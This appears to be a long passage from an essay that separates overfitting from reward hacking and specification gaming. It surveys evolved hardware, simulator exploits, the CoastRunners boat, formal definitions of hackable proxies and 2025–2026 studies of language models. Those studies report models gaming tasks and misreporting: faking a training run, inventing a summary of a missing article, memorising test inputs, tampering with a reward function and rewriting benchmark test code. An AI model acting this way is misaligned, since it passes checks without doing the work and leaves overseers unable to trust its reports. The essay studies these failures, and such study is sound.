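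### Several chips and several temperatures

Thompson proposed this remedy in the 1997 paper. He planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, run at different temperatures and supply voltages. He warned that this might not succeed.

Re-evolving the circuit for each new location would have been easy but would not have made it robust. After the move to the new region, the population recovered perfect performance within 100 generations. When Thompson moved the population back to the original region, the best candidate lost fitness again, although another member worked perfectly there.

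Thompson followed up with *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley, he took the final population from the first experiment and evolved it further on five chips, which he kept at the limits of a specified range of conditions, including temperature, power supply, output load and position on the chip. He found "a level of robustness" in four out of five cases. The varied conditions evidently helped, but it is hard to tell how much, because Gordon and Bentley don't say how robust the circuits were or whether a case was a chip or a run. The best test would be to try the circuits on a sixth chip that had played no part in selection.

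*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) provides clearer evidence. Thompson and Layzell again tested candidates under a range of conditions, but this time they also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuit could use or ignore, and the evolved circuit used it. Gordon and Bentley report that a digital simulation of the design behaved exactly like the real circuit. Such a simulation contains none of the quirks of a particular chip, so the new circuit probably didn't depend on them. The varied conditions can't explain all of the improvement, however, because the clock gave the circuit a reliable way to measure time.

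The variation also has to continue throughout evolution. Gordon and Bentley describe experiments by Stoica and colleagues, who took circuits that failed at extreme temperatures and evolved them further at those temperatures. The circuits recovered, but many then worked less well under ordinary conditions.

Fresh examples may not fix overfitting, even when it has been correctly diagnosed. Miller and Thomson evolved circuits to multiply two- and three-bit numbers, using only part of the table of correct answers. The circuits failed to generalise to the rest, even when the researchers drew a new random part of the table every generation. Gordon and Bentley attribute the failure partly to the task, in which each entry carries information that the others don't.

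### Faults that every trial shares

If every chip had the quirk, testing on more chips would never reveal that a circuit depended on it. Researchers who evolve solutions in a simulator face this problem, because every trial runs the same simulator code.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes on a cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for simulated heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator. The evolved programs were applying forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored values rolled over to zero and the simulator calculated no stress on the aircraft.

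In the earlier identity, the training error and the sampling gap were both close to zero, so the proxy gap accounted for almost the whole failure. The programs would still have scored well if Feldt had run the algorithm a thousand more times or tested them on held-out simulated aircraft. A similar problem can arise when evolved software patches pass their tests without fixing the program.

Nick Cheney and colleagues found a more elaborate fault while evolving soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and the steps became so large that the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which gave the robots extra energy and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team increased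 the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

### Noise and real tests

Researchers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the *reality gap*. A common remedy is to add noise by randomly varying quantities such as friction, sensor readings or starting positions from trial to trial. This turns one simulator into many slightly different ones, so it works much like adding chips. A solution that needs friction to have an exact value will fail in most trials and die out.

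Adding noise to a simulator cannot expose a fault that every noisy version shares. John Koza and colleagues evolved many circuits in simulation that would not work in practice because they relied on extremely high currents, which the simulator allowed. Varying the components slightly would not have ruled those currents out. The researchers would have needed to limit the current in the simulator or test the circuits on real hardware.

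Testing on real hardware changes the evaluation itself, but it is slow. Stoica and colleagues compromised by testing some candidates in each generation in simulation and others on a physical chip. In later work, they used several simulation models with a range of voltages and temperatures, then tested the final circuits under all of these conditions, and some failed. Gordon and Bentley report that every circuit that had gone through the full validation also worked when manufactured.

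Evolving solutions entirely on physical machines can also produce robust results. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small robots that had to drive towards a light. Many of the robots approached it by spinning. This looks less efficient than the standard hand-designed method, but it coped better with differences between individual robots, and the spinning robots were less likely to get stuck in corners.

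### A flying robot in 2026

These problems still occur in ordinary laboratory work. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, describes a student evolving virtual soft robots. The student first ran a standard genetic algorithm and sent the supervisor a graph of the best fitness in each generation. The fitness rose and then levelled off, as it would in a successful run.

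The supervisor knew that the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. It showed the robot flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation. Nobody could have told this from real progress by looking at the graph, because the simulator had calculated every point on it. The supervisor calls research "Kaggle Science", after the website that hosts machine learning competitions, when it concentrates so much on raising a measure that a high score masks a bad result. The post recommends visualising results and checking that they make sense, as do Lehman and colleagues. The supervisor adds that a flying robot is easy to spot, but the same thing could happen in problems where the failure is harder to see.

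## The view from AI safety: the objective was wrong

AI safety researchers tell many of the same stories as researchers in evolutionary computation, and they too blame the score. They also warn that the problem should get worse as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm is more likely to find a high-scoring behaviour that the designers forgot to rule out.

Many of their examples come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called an *agent* acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the total reward it collects is its *return*.

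### The boat race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the best-known example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course, though most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced.

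The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

Longer training would not have helped. If the average human score is 100, circling earns about 120 and finishing the course earns less. With more practice, the agent would estimate what each strategy earns more accurately and so prefer circling more strongly. An agent with less training might have raced better, because it might not have found the lagoon. There is also no sampling gap to close, since circling earns just as much in the next race as in the last one. Nearly the whole failure is proxy gap, in terms of the identity from the first section.

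Racing on more courses might teach the agent to finish, because finishing could be the best way to earn points on a course with no convenient lagoon. But under the same scoring rule, the agent would still earn more by circling wherever the targets reappeared quickly enough. If the habit of finishing carried over to the lagoon course, that would be because the agent had failed to maximise its score there.

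OpenAI did suggest training on many similar games, but in order to infer a "common sense" reward function that would replace the game's score. It also suggested having the agent imitate human players, most of whom try to finish, and having people rate the agent's behaviour. All three methods add information about the intended objective that the score doesn't contain. Clark and Amodei warned that an inferred reward could also be wrong. An agent might learn from many racing games that driving off the road carries a small penalty, then apply this where leaving the road matters a great deal.

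### A list and an essay

In 2018, the researcher Victoria Krakovna combined several collections of such cases into one list and announced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The list covers reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms. Krakovna wanted behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and attributed them to poorly specified objectives. Like the evolutionary anecdotes, the list can't show how common such failures are.

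By 2020, the list had about 60 examples, and a group at DeepMind based an essay on it, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead.

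The essay attributes such behaviour to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". A researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score might even welcome the flipped block as evidence that it can. DeepMind's AlphaGo found its surprising Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol through the same kind of search, but in that case the task was specified correctly.

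Krakovna and colleagues treat the boat's targets as *shaping rewards*, small rewards along the way that make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy earns the most unless they are potential-based, which roughly means that each reward equals the change in some measure of how good the agent's position is. If the boat gained a point for every metre forward along the course and lost one for every metre back, a full circle would earn nothing. This fix changes the reward and requires no additional races.

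However, the essay's idea of a specification is broad. It includes the training environment as well as the reward, and cases where a reward model trained on human judgements generalises poorly and so supplies the wrong reward. A reward model that fits the judgements it has seen but fails on new ones has overfitted in the narrow sense, and the essay's suggested remedy is indeed more human feedback.

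*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), an introduction for policymakers, applies the idea more broadly. It describes making few errors on a given set of training images as a proxy for classifying any image correctly. On that reading, all overfitting is a kind of misspecification. This mirrors Langford's broad definition of "overfitting", and the word "misspecification" alone is no more help in choosing a remedy.

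Rudner and Toner also supply terms that can help distinguish the two faults. They call the intended objective the *ideal specification*, the proxy the *design specification*, and the system's actual behaviour the *revealed specification*. If the design specification means the score on all cases, not just the training set, a bad proxy is a difference between the ideal and design specifications, while overfitting is a difference between the design and revealed specifications.

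### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

For years, researchers used the boat to explain reward hacking without defining it exactly. Cassidy Laidlaw opened a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, with the same example and said that people more or less know reward hacking when they see it, but that it is hard to define formally.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition. Write *J*(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

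*J*proxy(π′) > *J*proxy(π) and *J*true(π′) < *J*true(π)

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is unhackable, because it omits the kitchen but never gives a worse result a higher score than a better one.

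A reward that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of one point per room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) earns more points than cleaning the kitchen alone.

The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe for a robot with fixed choices, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else. Under the proxy, this policy has an expected score of 0.5, while reliably cleaning the kitchen scores 0. But the first policy is worth 0.5 to the owner and the second is worth 1.

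Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value or if the proxy and the true reward rank every policy identically. A constant proxy gives no guidance, and a proxy with an identical ranking is as good as the true reward, so any useful simplification that changes the ranking can be hacked.

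The proof relies on being able to adjust random policies by tiny amounts. If two policies tie on the proxy but one has a lower true reward, a small change can put the worse one ahead on the proxy while its true reward stays lower. The same argument works in reverse, so an unhackable proxy must have exactly the same ties as the true reward. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Two such sums with the same ties must rank policies in either the same order or the opposite order, and a proxy that ranks them in the opposite order is hackable.

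With a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. Gradually altering the true reward until two policies tie, just before their ranking would reverse, produces such a proxy. It no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it reverses no rankings, and a finite set leaves no policies in between to exploit the tie. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set, which is why the two-room proxy was safe at first. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help in the same way, because small adjustments are still possible.

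These results concern expected returns, which are averages over infinitely many episodes. A hackable proxy can therefore mislead even without sampling error, so the problem is different from overfitting in the narrow sense.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, no matter how small the loss or how unlikely the agent is to encounter that pair. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which are mostly harmless and which an agent optimizing the proxy is very unlikely to find. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a later theoretical paper on the methods commonly used to train language models, argues that the effect of a reward error depends on the combination of proxy, starting policy and learning algorithm. The theorem therefore supports the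 claim that almost any proxy *could* mislead, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents make the problem worse. They wrote nine faulty proxies for the true reward across four simulated environments: traffic control, the response to COVID in a city modelled on Austin, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a concept by the wrong quantity, and one monitored only part of the road. They trained each agent on a proxy and then measured its true reward.

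They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. As further checks, they varied training length in Riverraid, the precision of the cars' controls in traffic, and the amount of infection testing in the COVID simulation.

| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
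| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

One traffic agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal included short journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it lengthened the average journey because some passengers never arrived.

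If the larger network had overfitted in the narrow sense, it would have achieved a high average speed in training and a lower one in new simulated traffic. But blocking the ramp raises the average speed in any similar traffic, so more simulation would only have confirmed the good score. Switching to a smaller network, a standard cure for overfitting, would still have improved journey times, and an engineer who tried it might easily have concluded that the large one had overfitted. Pan and colleagues themselves write that more capable agents tend to "overfit the proxy reward".

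The five failures out of nine don't show how often real projects fail this way, because the researchers designed the faults. Increasing network size also isn't always harmful. In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and for shooting as little as possible, and larger networks improved the actual game score too. But longer training eventually reduced true reward with another Riverraid proxy, although the table lists no failures for that game.

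The insulin case depends on whose objective counts. The larger network gave safer treatment but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true goal to be the lowest expected cost for a patient with little money, and they priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. A patient who cared only about health would have preferred the larger network.

### Do stronger language models cheat more?

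Pan and colleagues trained small networks for single tasks. Experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026 have given mixed results on the same relation.

The closest match is in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). After reinforcement learning on a proxy reward, a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the proxy 8% of the time, while three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters exploited it 45% to 50% of the time.

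*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, using eight settings built to give them an opportunity to cheat. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the grader checks only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of the missing article. In four pairs of models, the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated between 32% and 170% more often than the earlier version. Part of this increase may be due to greater competence, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Letting models reason for longer had only a weak effect on how often they cheated.

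*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a larger difference between two DeepSeek models built on the same base. V3, which learned mostly from example answers after its initial training, exploited 0.6% of tasks, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9%. The two models' later training differed throughout, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set of tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, and stronger models did better on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, and more search didn't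 reliably remove this gap.

These findings may be compatible. In the traffic simulation, even small networks could merge, but only a larger one discovered the trick of blocking the ramp. In *SpecBench*, passing the visible tests was easy but building a program that worked as a whole was hard, so extra ability mostly helped models solve the task honestly. Thaman's results fit this explanation, since models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants.

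*SpecBench* also shows how the labels "reward hacking" and "overfitting" overlap. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden test results the "reward hacking gap". Some of the gap is clearly deliberate exploitation of the tests, as when a 2,900-line "compiler" memorised the test inputs. But a weak programmer who tried in good faith to make the features work together and failed would also produce a gap, and many engineers would call any such gap overfitting. Thaman similarly lists "overfitting visible checks" as a type of reward hacking.

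*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models on a small text version of the boat race. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells to keep collecting the same reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks, because GPT-5-mini did worse on the proxy as well as on the true goal, averaging 9.4 points on the visible reward against Qwen's 24.1. The prompt also didn't explain the task or the reward, so GPT-5-mini may just have misunderstood the game. The paper's training experiments are more convincing, because reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap between visible and hidden reward in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

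Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models reward hack more *often*, but that they do it in more sophisticated ways. A report by the software company Cursor found more reward hacking in more capable models, except for GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gives models tests that they can pass only by cheating, also found more of it in more capable models, except for Claude models. The warning that better algorithms make specification more important has held up better than any simple rule about model size.

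### Two behaviours with one name

Many of the language-model studies measure something different from what happened to the boat. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the term covers two behaviours that need different remedies.

The post calls one of them *misspecified-reward exploitation*, in which training reinforces a behaviour that scores well on the training reward but that the developers would not have wanted to reward. The boat is an example, as is a chatbot that learns to flatter people because its reward model gives flattery high scores. Nobody can diagnose this from the behaviour alone, because it depends on which reward the developers used in training.

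The other is *task gaming*, where a model cheats on a task described in the prompt. The evaluation group METR asked models to make a training script run faster without changing what it did. After several failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview made the script copy an existing model and add random noise so that it would look as if training had taken place. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models cheat even though they show awareness that users don't want this.

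The two often occur together, as when training rewards a model for cheating on coding tests, but they can also occur separately. The flattering chatbot need not cheat on any task, and researchers have produced task gaming by training a model on documents about reward hacking, and even by training with perfectly accurate labels. The post also mentions a more speculative route, in which a correct reward teaches a model to be persistent and this later leads it to cheat. That would be closer to goal misgeneralisation than to a faulty reward.

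The right repair depends on why the model cheated. If the training reward favoured cheating, developers should fix the reward or make the training environment harder to exploit. If it didn't, the reward and environment may not need fixing, and the post suggests working instead on the model's dispositions, so that it is less determined to appear successful and more willing to admit defeat. A safety researcher who sees cheating and assumes a faulty reward could choose the wrong repair, much like an engineer who assumes overfitting.

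Changing the prompt is another possible remedy, but the results are very uneven. In one part of *ImpossibleBench*, a suitable prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% without any change to its training. But on one task in METR's results, which Rogero reprints, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. A model that cheats after being told not to also violates the literal specification in its prompt, so even "specification gaming" is an awkward name unless the specification means the grader.

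Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues mention both senses of "reward hacking" in a footnote and say that they measure behaviour after training. They found that reinforcement learning increased cheating, but this doesn't establish why. The models might have earned reward for similar cheating in training, or they might have generalised from honest problem-solving.

The main reply is that exploiting a faulty reward and gaming a task are the same behaviour in a *reward seeker*, a model that values reward for its own sake and can work out how its training assigns it. For such a model, getting a high training reward is the task. If it flatters people because it has inferred that flattery scores well, it is doing both at once. The post accepts this, with the minor qualification that the model inferred the task rather than being told it. It still argues for keeping the terms separate because, as far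 as the author knows, nobody has yet observed a reward seeker.

In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that current models look for unintended ways to appear to have completed a task, which differs from trying to maximise the reward signal. Claude tampered with its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials of an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged it to do so. A commenter replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 do seem to be trying to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to human intention, and that reinforcement learning may push smarter models further in that direction.

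Newer evidence gives that reply some support. Rogero describes a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that gave o3 conflicting beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader would reward. This result makes the absence of reward seekers less certain than the post suggests, although a model can learn to favour what graders reward without valuing reward for its own sake.

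## How textbooks, forums and practitioners use the two ideas

Two engineers can give a failure different names and still fix it the same way. Confusion does harm when someone acts on the wrong explanation. Researchers could measure how often this happens by giving practitioners several failing systems with known faults and asking what they would change, but nobody seems to have published such a study. Indirect evidence comes from what textbooks teach, how people argue about failures online, and an experiment in which researchers watched 30 people design a reward.

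### What textbooks teach

In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, an article of practical lessons for practitioners, Domingos writes, "Everyone in machine learning knows about overfitting." Textbooks treat overfitting as a core technical topic, so students have plenty of chances to learn about it. The choice of measure tends to come up elsewhere.

In *Overfitting*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, David Poole and Alan Mackworth define overfitting as making predictions from regularities that appear in the training examples but not in the test examples or the wider world. They describe three remedies: regularisation, cross-validation and pseudocounts. Pseudocounts would help the website that ranks restaurants by average star rating. The site acts as if every restaurant had *c* extra ratings, each equal to the average *a*₀ across all restaurants, and predicts

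(*c* × *a*₀ + sum of actual ratings) / (*c* + number of actual ratings)

If *a*₀ and *c* are both 3, a restaurant with a single five-star review gets a prediction of 3.5 instead of 5. A restaurant with a thousand five-star reviews gets 4.99, because the imaginary ratings hardly count. This is sensible if the reviewers are ordinary diners, but if they are the owner's friends, the prediction depends almost entirely on the friends' ratings. The other two remedies don't fix this either, since both work only if the ratings measure the right thing.

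Poole and Mackworth cover reward hacking six chapters later, in a section called *Social Impact*. They define it as an agent optimising a reward by doing something the reward's designer did not intend, and list it among five challenges for using reinforcement learning in the real world. A student could easily learn overfitting as a technical problem and reward hacking as a social one, without having to decide which explains a particular failure.

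Domingos brings the two ideas closer together. He notes that an algorithm may optimise a different function from the one its designers care about, partly because theirs may be hard to optimise and partly because they only have training data. He concentrates on the second reason. Engineers have to use training error as a stand-in for test error, so the objective is "only a proxy for the true goal". An AI safety researcher could say the same about the points in the boat race. But Domingos's true goal is accuracy on new examples, and his remedies include held-out data, regularisation and significance tests. Someone who learned the word "proxy" from him might well mistake a warning about bad proxies for one about overfitting.

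In reinforcement learning, designers usually have to write the reward themselves, so textbooks can hardly avoid discussing reward design. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard introduction advises that the reward should tell an agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth, Knox and colleagues quote this advice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and point out that Sutton and Barto break it themselves when they encourage an agent to explore by adding a bonus to its reward that grows with the square root of elapsed time. Hahsler's university lecture *Reward Engineering* draws on section 17.4 of the book, which comes late enough that a reader who stops early will miss it. Another textbook, *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has a self-described "short chapter" called *Rewards*, which includes the potential for exploitation.

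Andrew Ng comes closest to teaching people to choose between the two explanations. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a book about running machine learning projects, has a chapter called "When to change dev/test sets and metrics". A dev (development) set is held-out data that a team uses to compare models during development. According to 1cademy's *Changing Dev/Test Sets or the Metric*, a set of study notes on the book, one warning sign is that the dev set and metric rank one model higher while the team thinks another is better for the product. This can happen because the dev set comes from the wrong distribution, the team has overfitted to it, or the metric measures something other than what the project needs.

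Ng recommends getting more dev set data when the dev set has been overfitted, as 1cademy's *Response to Overfitting the Development Set* records, and changing the metric when the metric is bad. His example of a bad metric, in the notes *When to change dev/test sets and metrics*, comes from an app that finds pictures of cats. Classifier A is more accurate than classifier B but occasionally lets a pornographic image through, which makes A unacceptable. A would still be more accurate than B on a larger dev set with the same mix of pictures.

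Ng's company also teaches the distinction in an 11-minute lesson in its course *Structuring Machine Learning Projects*. The warning sign is the same for all three causes, though, so a team that notices it still has to work out which remedy it needs.

### What people mean by overfitting

Ben Recht, who worked on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, thinks much of the standard teaching about overfitting is wrong. In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, Recht (2025) disputes the usual account of the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error from a model that misses the real pattern, and variance is error from a model that is too sensitive to its particular sample. Recht accepts that squared error splits into such terms, but he says one need not rise when the other falls, and both can be zero.

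In a companion post, he lists lessons from his first machine learning class that he says are still common in popular textbooks. They include the claims that a model that fits its training data perfectly won't generalise, that high-capacity models don't generalise, that good test results require regularisation, and that checking a held-out set too many times leads to overfitting. He calls all of this "terrible advice". His own procedure is to collect as much data as possible, split it into training and test sets, find many models that fit the training set perfectly, and choose the one with the lowest test error.

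Part of the dispute is about what "overfitting" means. The abstract *What is overfitting?* separates two concepts that the literature often mixes. One is a large difference between training and test error. The other is a model that generalises worse than a simpler one would have. Several of the claims Recht criticises depend on the second concept, because they assume that simpler models generalise better. Neither concept covers a model that generalises well on the wrong measure.

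Recht uses "overfitting" in at least three ways, according to *train test split* (2025), a blog post about his work. *Statistical* overfitting occurs because any finite test set gives an imprecise estimate. *Adaptive* overfitting occurs when people look at the test set too often and then do badly on new examples from the same source. *Contextual* overfitting, another name for distribution shift, occurs when the new data differ from the training data. The usual remedies for the three are different, and whether the measure is right is a separate question.

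The post also includes a simulation whose results partly contradict Recht. Its author built a small benchmark with 400 training examples and 100 test examples, trained models with 24 different settings, and kept whichever did best on the test set. Over 600 repetitions, the winner's test accuracy averaged 1.5 percentage points above its true accuracy. The effect is real, but the test set was tiny. For a single model with a true accuracy of 91%, the standard error is about 2.9 points on 100 examples, so the highest score can easily owe something to luck. On 10,000 examples, the standard error is about 0.3 points.

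Overfitting seems to be less of a problem in larger contests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Competitors could check their progress repeatedly on a public ranking. A separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These findings suggest that engineers should suspect overfitting from repeated use of the test set less often than their textbooks imply. It is probably not the main reason when a model passes a large held-out test and then fails in use. But Recht's procedure can't detect a bad measure. The help desk could follow all four of his steps and still end up with an excellent predictor of which tickets close within a day.

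### Lambert's distinction

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert first calls over-optimisation "similar to over-fitting", and describes overfitting as training on data that is too narrow for the later evaluations. A few paragraphs later, he says the two differ "in a subtle but important way".

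Lambert now explains that in overfitting, the model memorises its training examples. Its accuracy improves on those examples and gets worse on held-out ones, but both figures measure the same task. In over-optimisation, the model gets better at earning a high score from the reward model, but that score diverges from what users want because "the metric itself was never quite right". Lambert's explanation clearly distinguishes the sampling gap from the proxy gap.

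Lambert doesn't always keep to it. He says that too much reinforcement learning makes a language model less useful, and calls this a type of over-optimisation known from many applications of reinforcement learning. His citation for this is *A study on overfitting in deep reinforcement learning* (2018), by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues.

Lambert also illustrates over-optimisation with an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preference judgements in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a language model to score well on the first reward model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. By Lambert's definition, this looks more like overfitting, because the two reward models measure the same thing using different samples of judgements. If the judgements in both halves had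 favoured long, confident answers over correct ones, both reward models would probably have learned this preference, and the scores might have kept rising together while the answers got worse.

The two faults can be hard to separate in RLHF, because a language model can exploit the mistakes of an overfitted reward model. Lambert lists such overfitting among several possible sources of error and says researchers still don't know which of them cause the failures people see. In one of his examples, a language model repeats rare tokens (fragments of text) because of a quirk in how the reward model was trained. More human judgements might well remove that quirk, but they wouldn't remove a genuine human preference for long answers.

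Lambert also disputes a popular diagnosis of why several chatbots refused harmless requests in 2023 because of words like "kill". One wouldn't explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. People said the models had "too much RLHF", which suggests that developers should have trained them less. Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame the training method. He attributes the balance between safety and usefulness to the method combined with the developers' guidelines for the training data, and adds that deployment settings such as the system prompt also mattered. The accepted remedy is to change the training data. This is the book's clearest example of people blaming too much optimisation when the target needed to change, although Lambert doesn't say whether any developer acted on the wrong diagnosis.

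### Two arguments on Hacker News

In 2018, readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued about an article on Thompson's evolved circuit, which did not work reliably on other chips. One reader wrote that "even evolutionary algorithms are susceptible to overfitting", since the circuit worked under the test conditions but not in the wider range the researchers expected. Another blamed a loophole "in the way the problem is encoded", which sounds more like a faulty objective. A third thought a proper attempt would need many more test cases, because the circuit probably wouldn't work across the chip's full temperature range.

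A fourth reader told the others to ignore the "naysayers" and said it was naive to dismiss the method as overfitting, because evolution had found a solution outside the normal rules for programming the chip. This reader did not deny that the circuit failed on other chips, but objected mainly to using "overfitting" as a put-down. Someone else suggested that overfitting could be useful, for example to tune each wind turbine to its own hardware. The intended objective would then be different, since a controller can depend on one turbine's quirks if the owner only wants it to run that turbine.

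The second argument took place in April 2026, after a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published a paper on benchmarks for AI agents. The team had obtained near-perfect scores on every benchmark it attacked without solving any tasks. On FieldWorkArena, it only had to send an empty answer. On Terminal-Bench, it replaced system programs with versions it controlled.

One reader found this uninteresting and assumed that companies mainly game benchmarks by training on data that closely matches the test questions. Another replied that the paper was about "very blatant cheating, not just overfitting/benchmaxxing". ("Benchmaxxing" is slang for training a model to do well on benchmarks.) Similarly, a third said that the exploits changed the test code so that it always reported a pass, and didn't even involve training on the test data.

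These readers had good reason to insist on the difference. One commenter recommended a benchmark that uses only problems from the previous 30 days, so that models can't have seen the answers in training. Recent problems would not stop an agent that can rewrite the test code. A commenter who works on a benchmark for security investigations described separate precautions for the two problems. The team checks whether models already know the answers, and it keeps the test code and answers outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent runs.

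Other readers doubted that the paper showed much about published scores. Several said it described possible ways to cheat rather than what models actually do, though another pointed to a section of the paper on cases that had already happened. One reader argued that if FieldWorkArena really accepted any answer, nearly every agent on its leaderboard would score close to 100%. They don't, so the team may have found a bug in unused scoring code.

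The people in these threads chose to comment, and there is no reason to think they represent engineers in general. The threads show two ways of using "overfitting". In the first, some readers applied it to a failure without agreeing on the cause. In the second, at least one reader used it for a specific type of fault and objected when someone treated cheating as the same thing.

### Thirty people design a reward

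In a preliminary survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The main study involved 30 people from four American research universities: a postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Booth and colleagues call them experts, which slightly overstates the experience of anyone who had only taken a course.

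The task was set in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls blocking some routes. On each of 200 steps, an agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. On every step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

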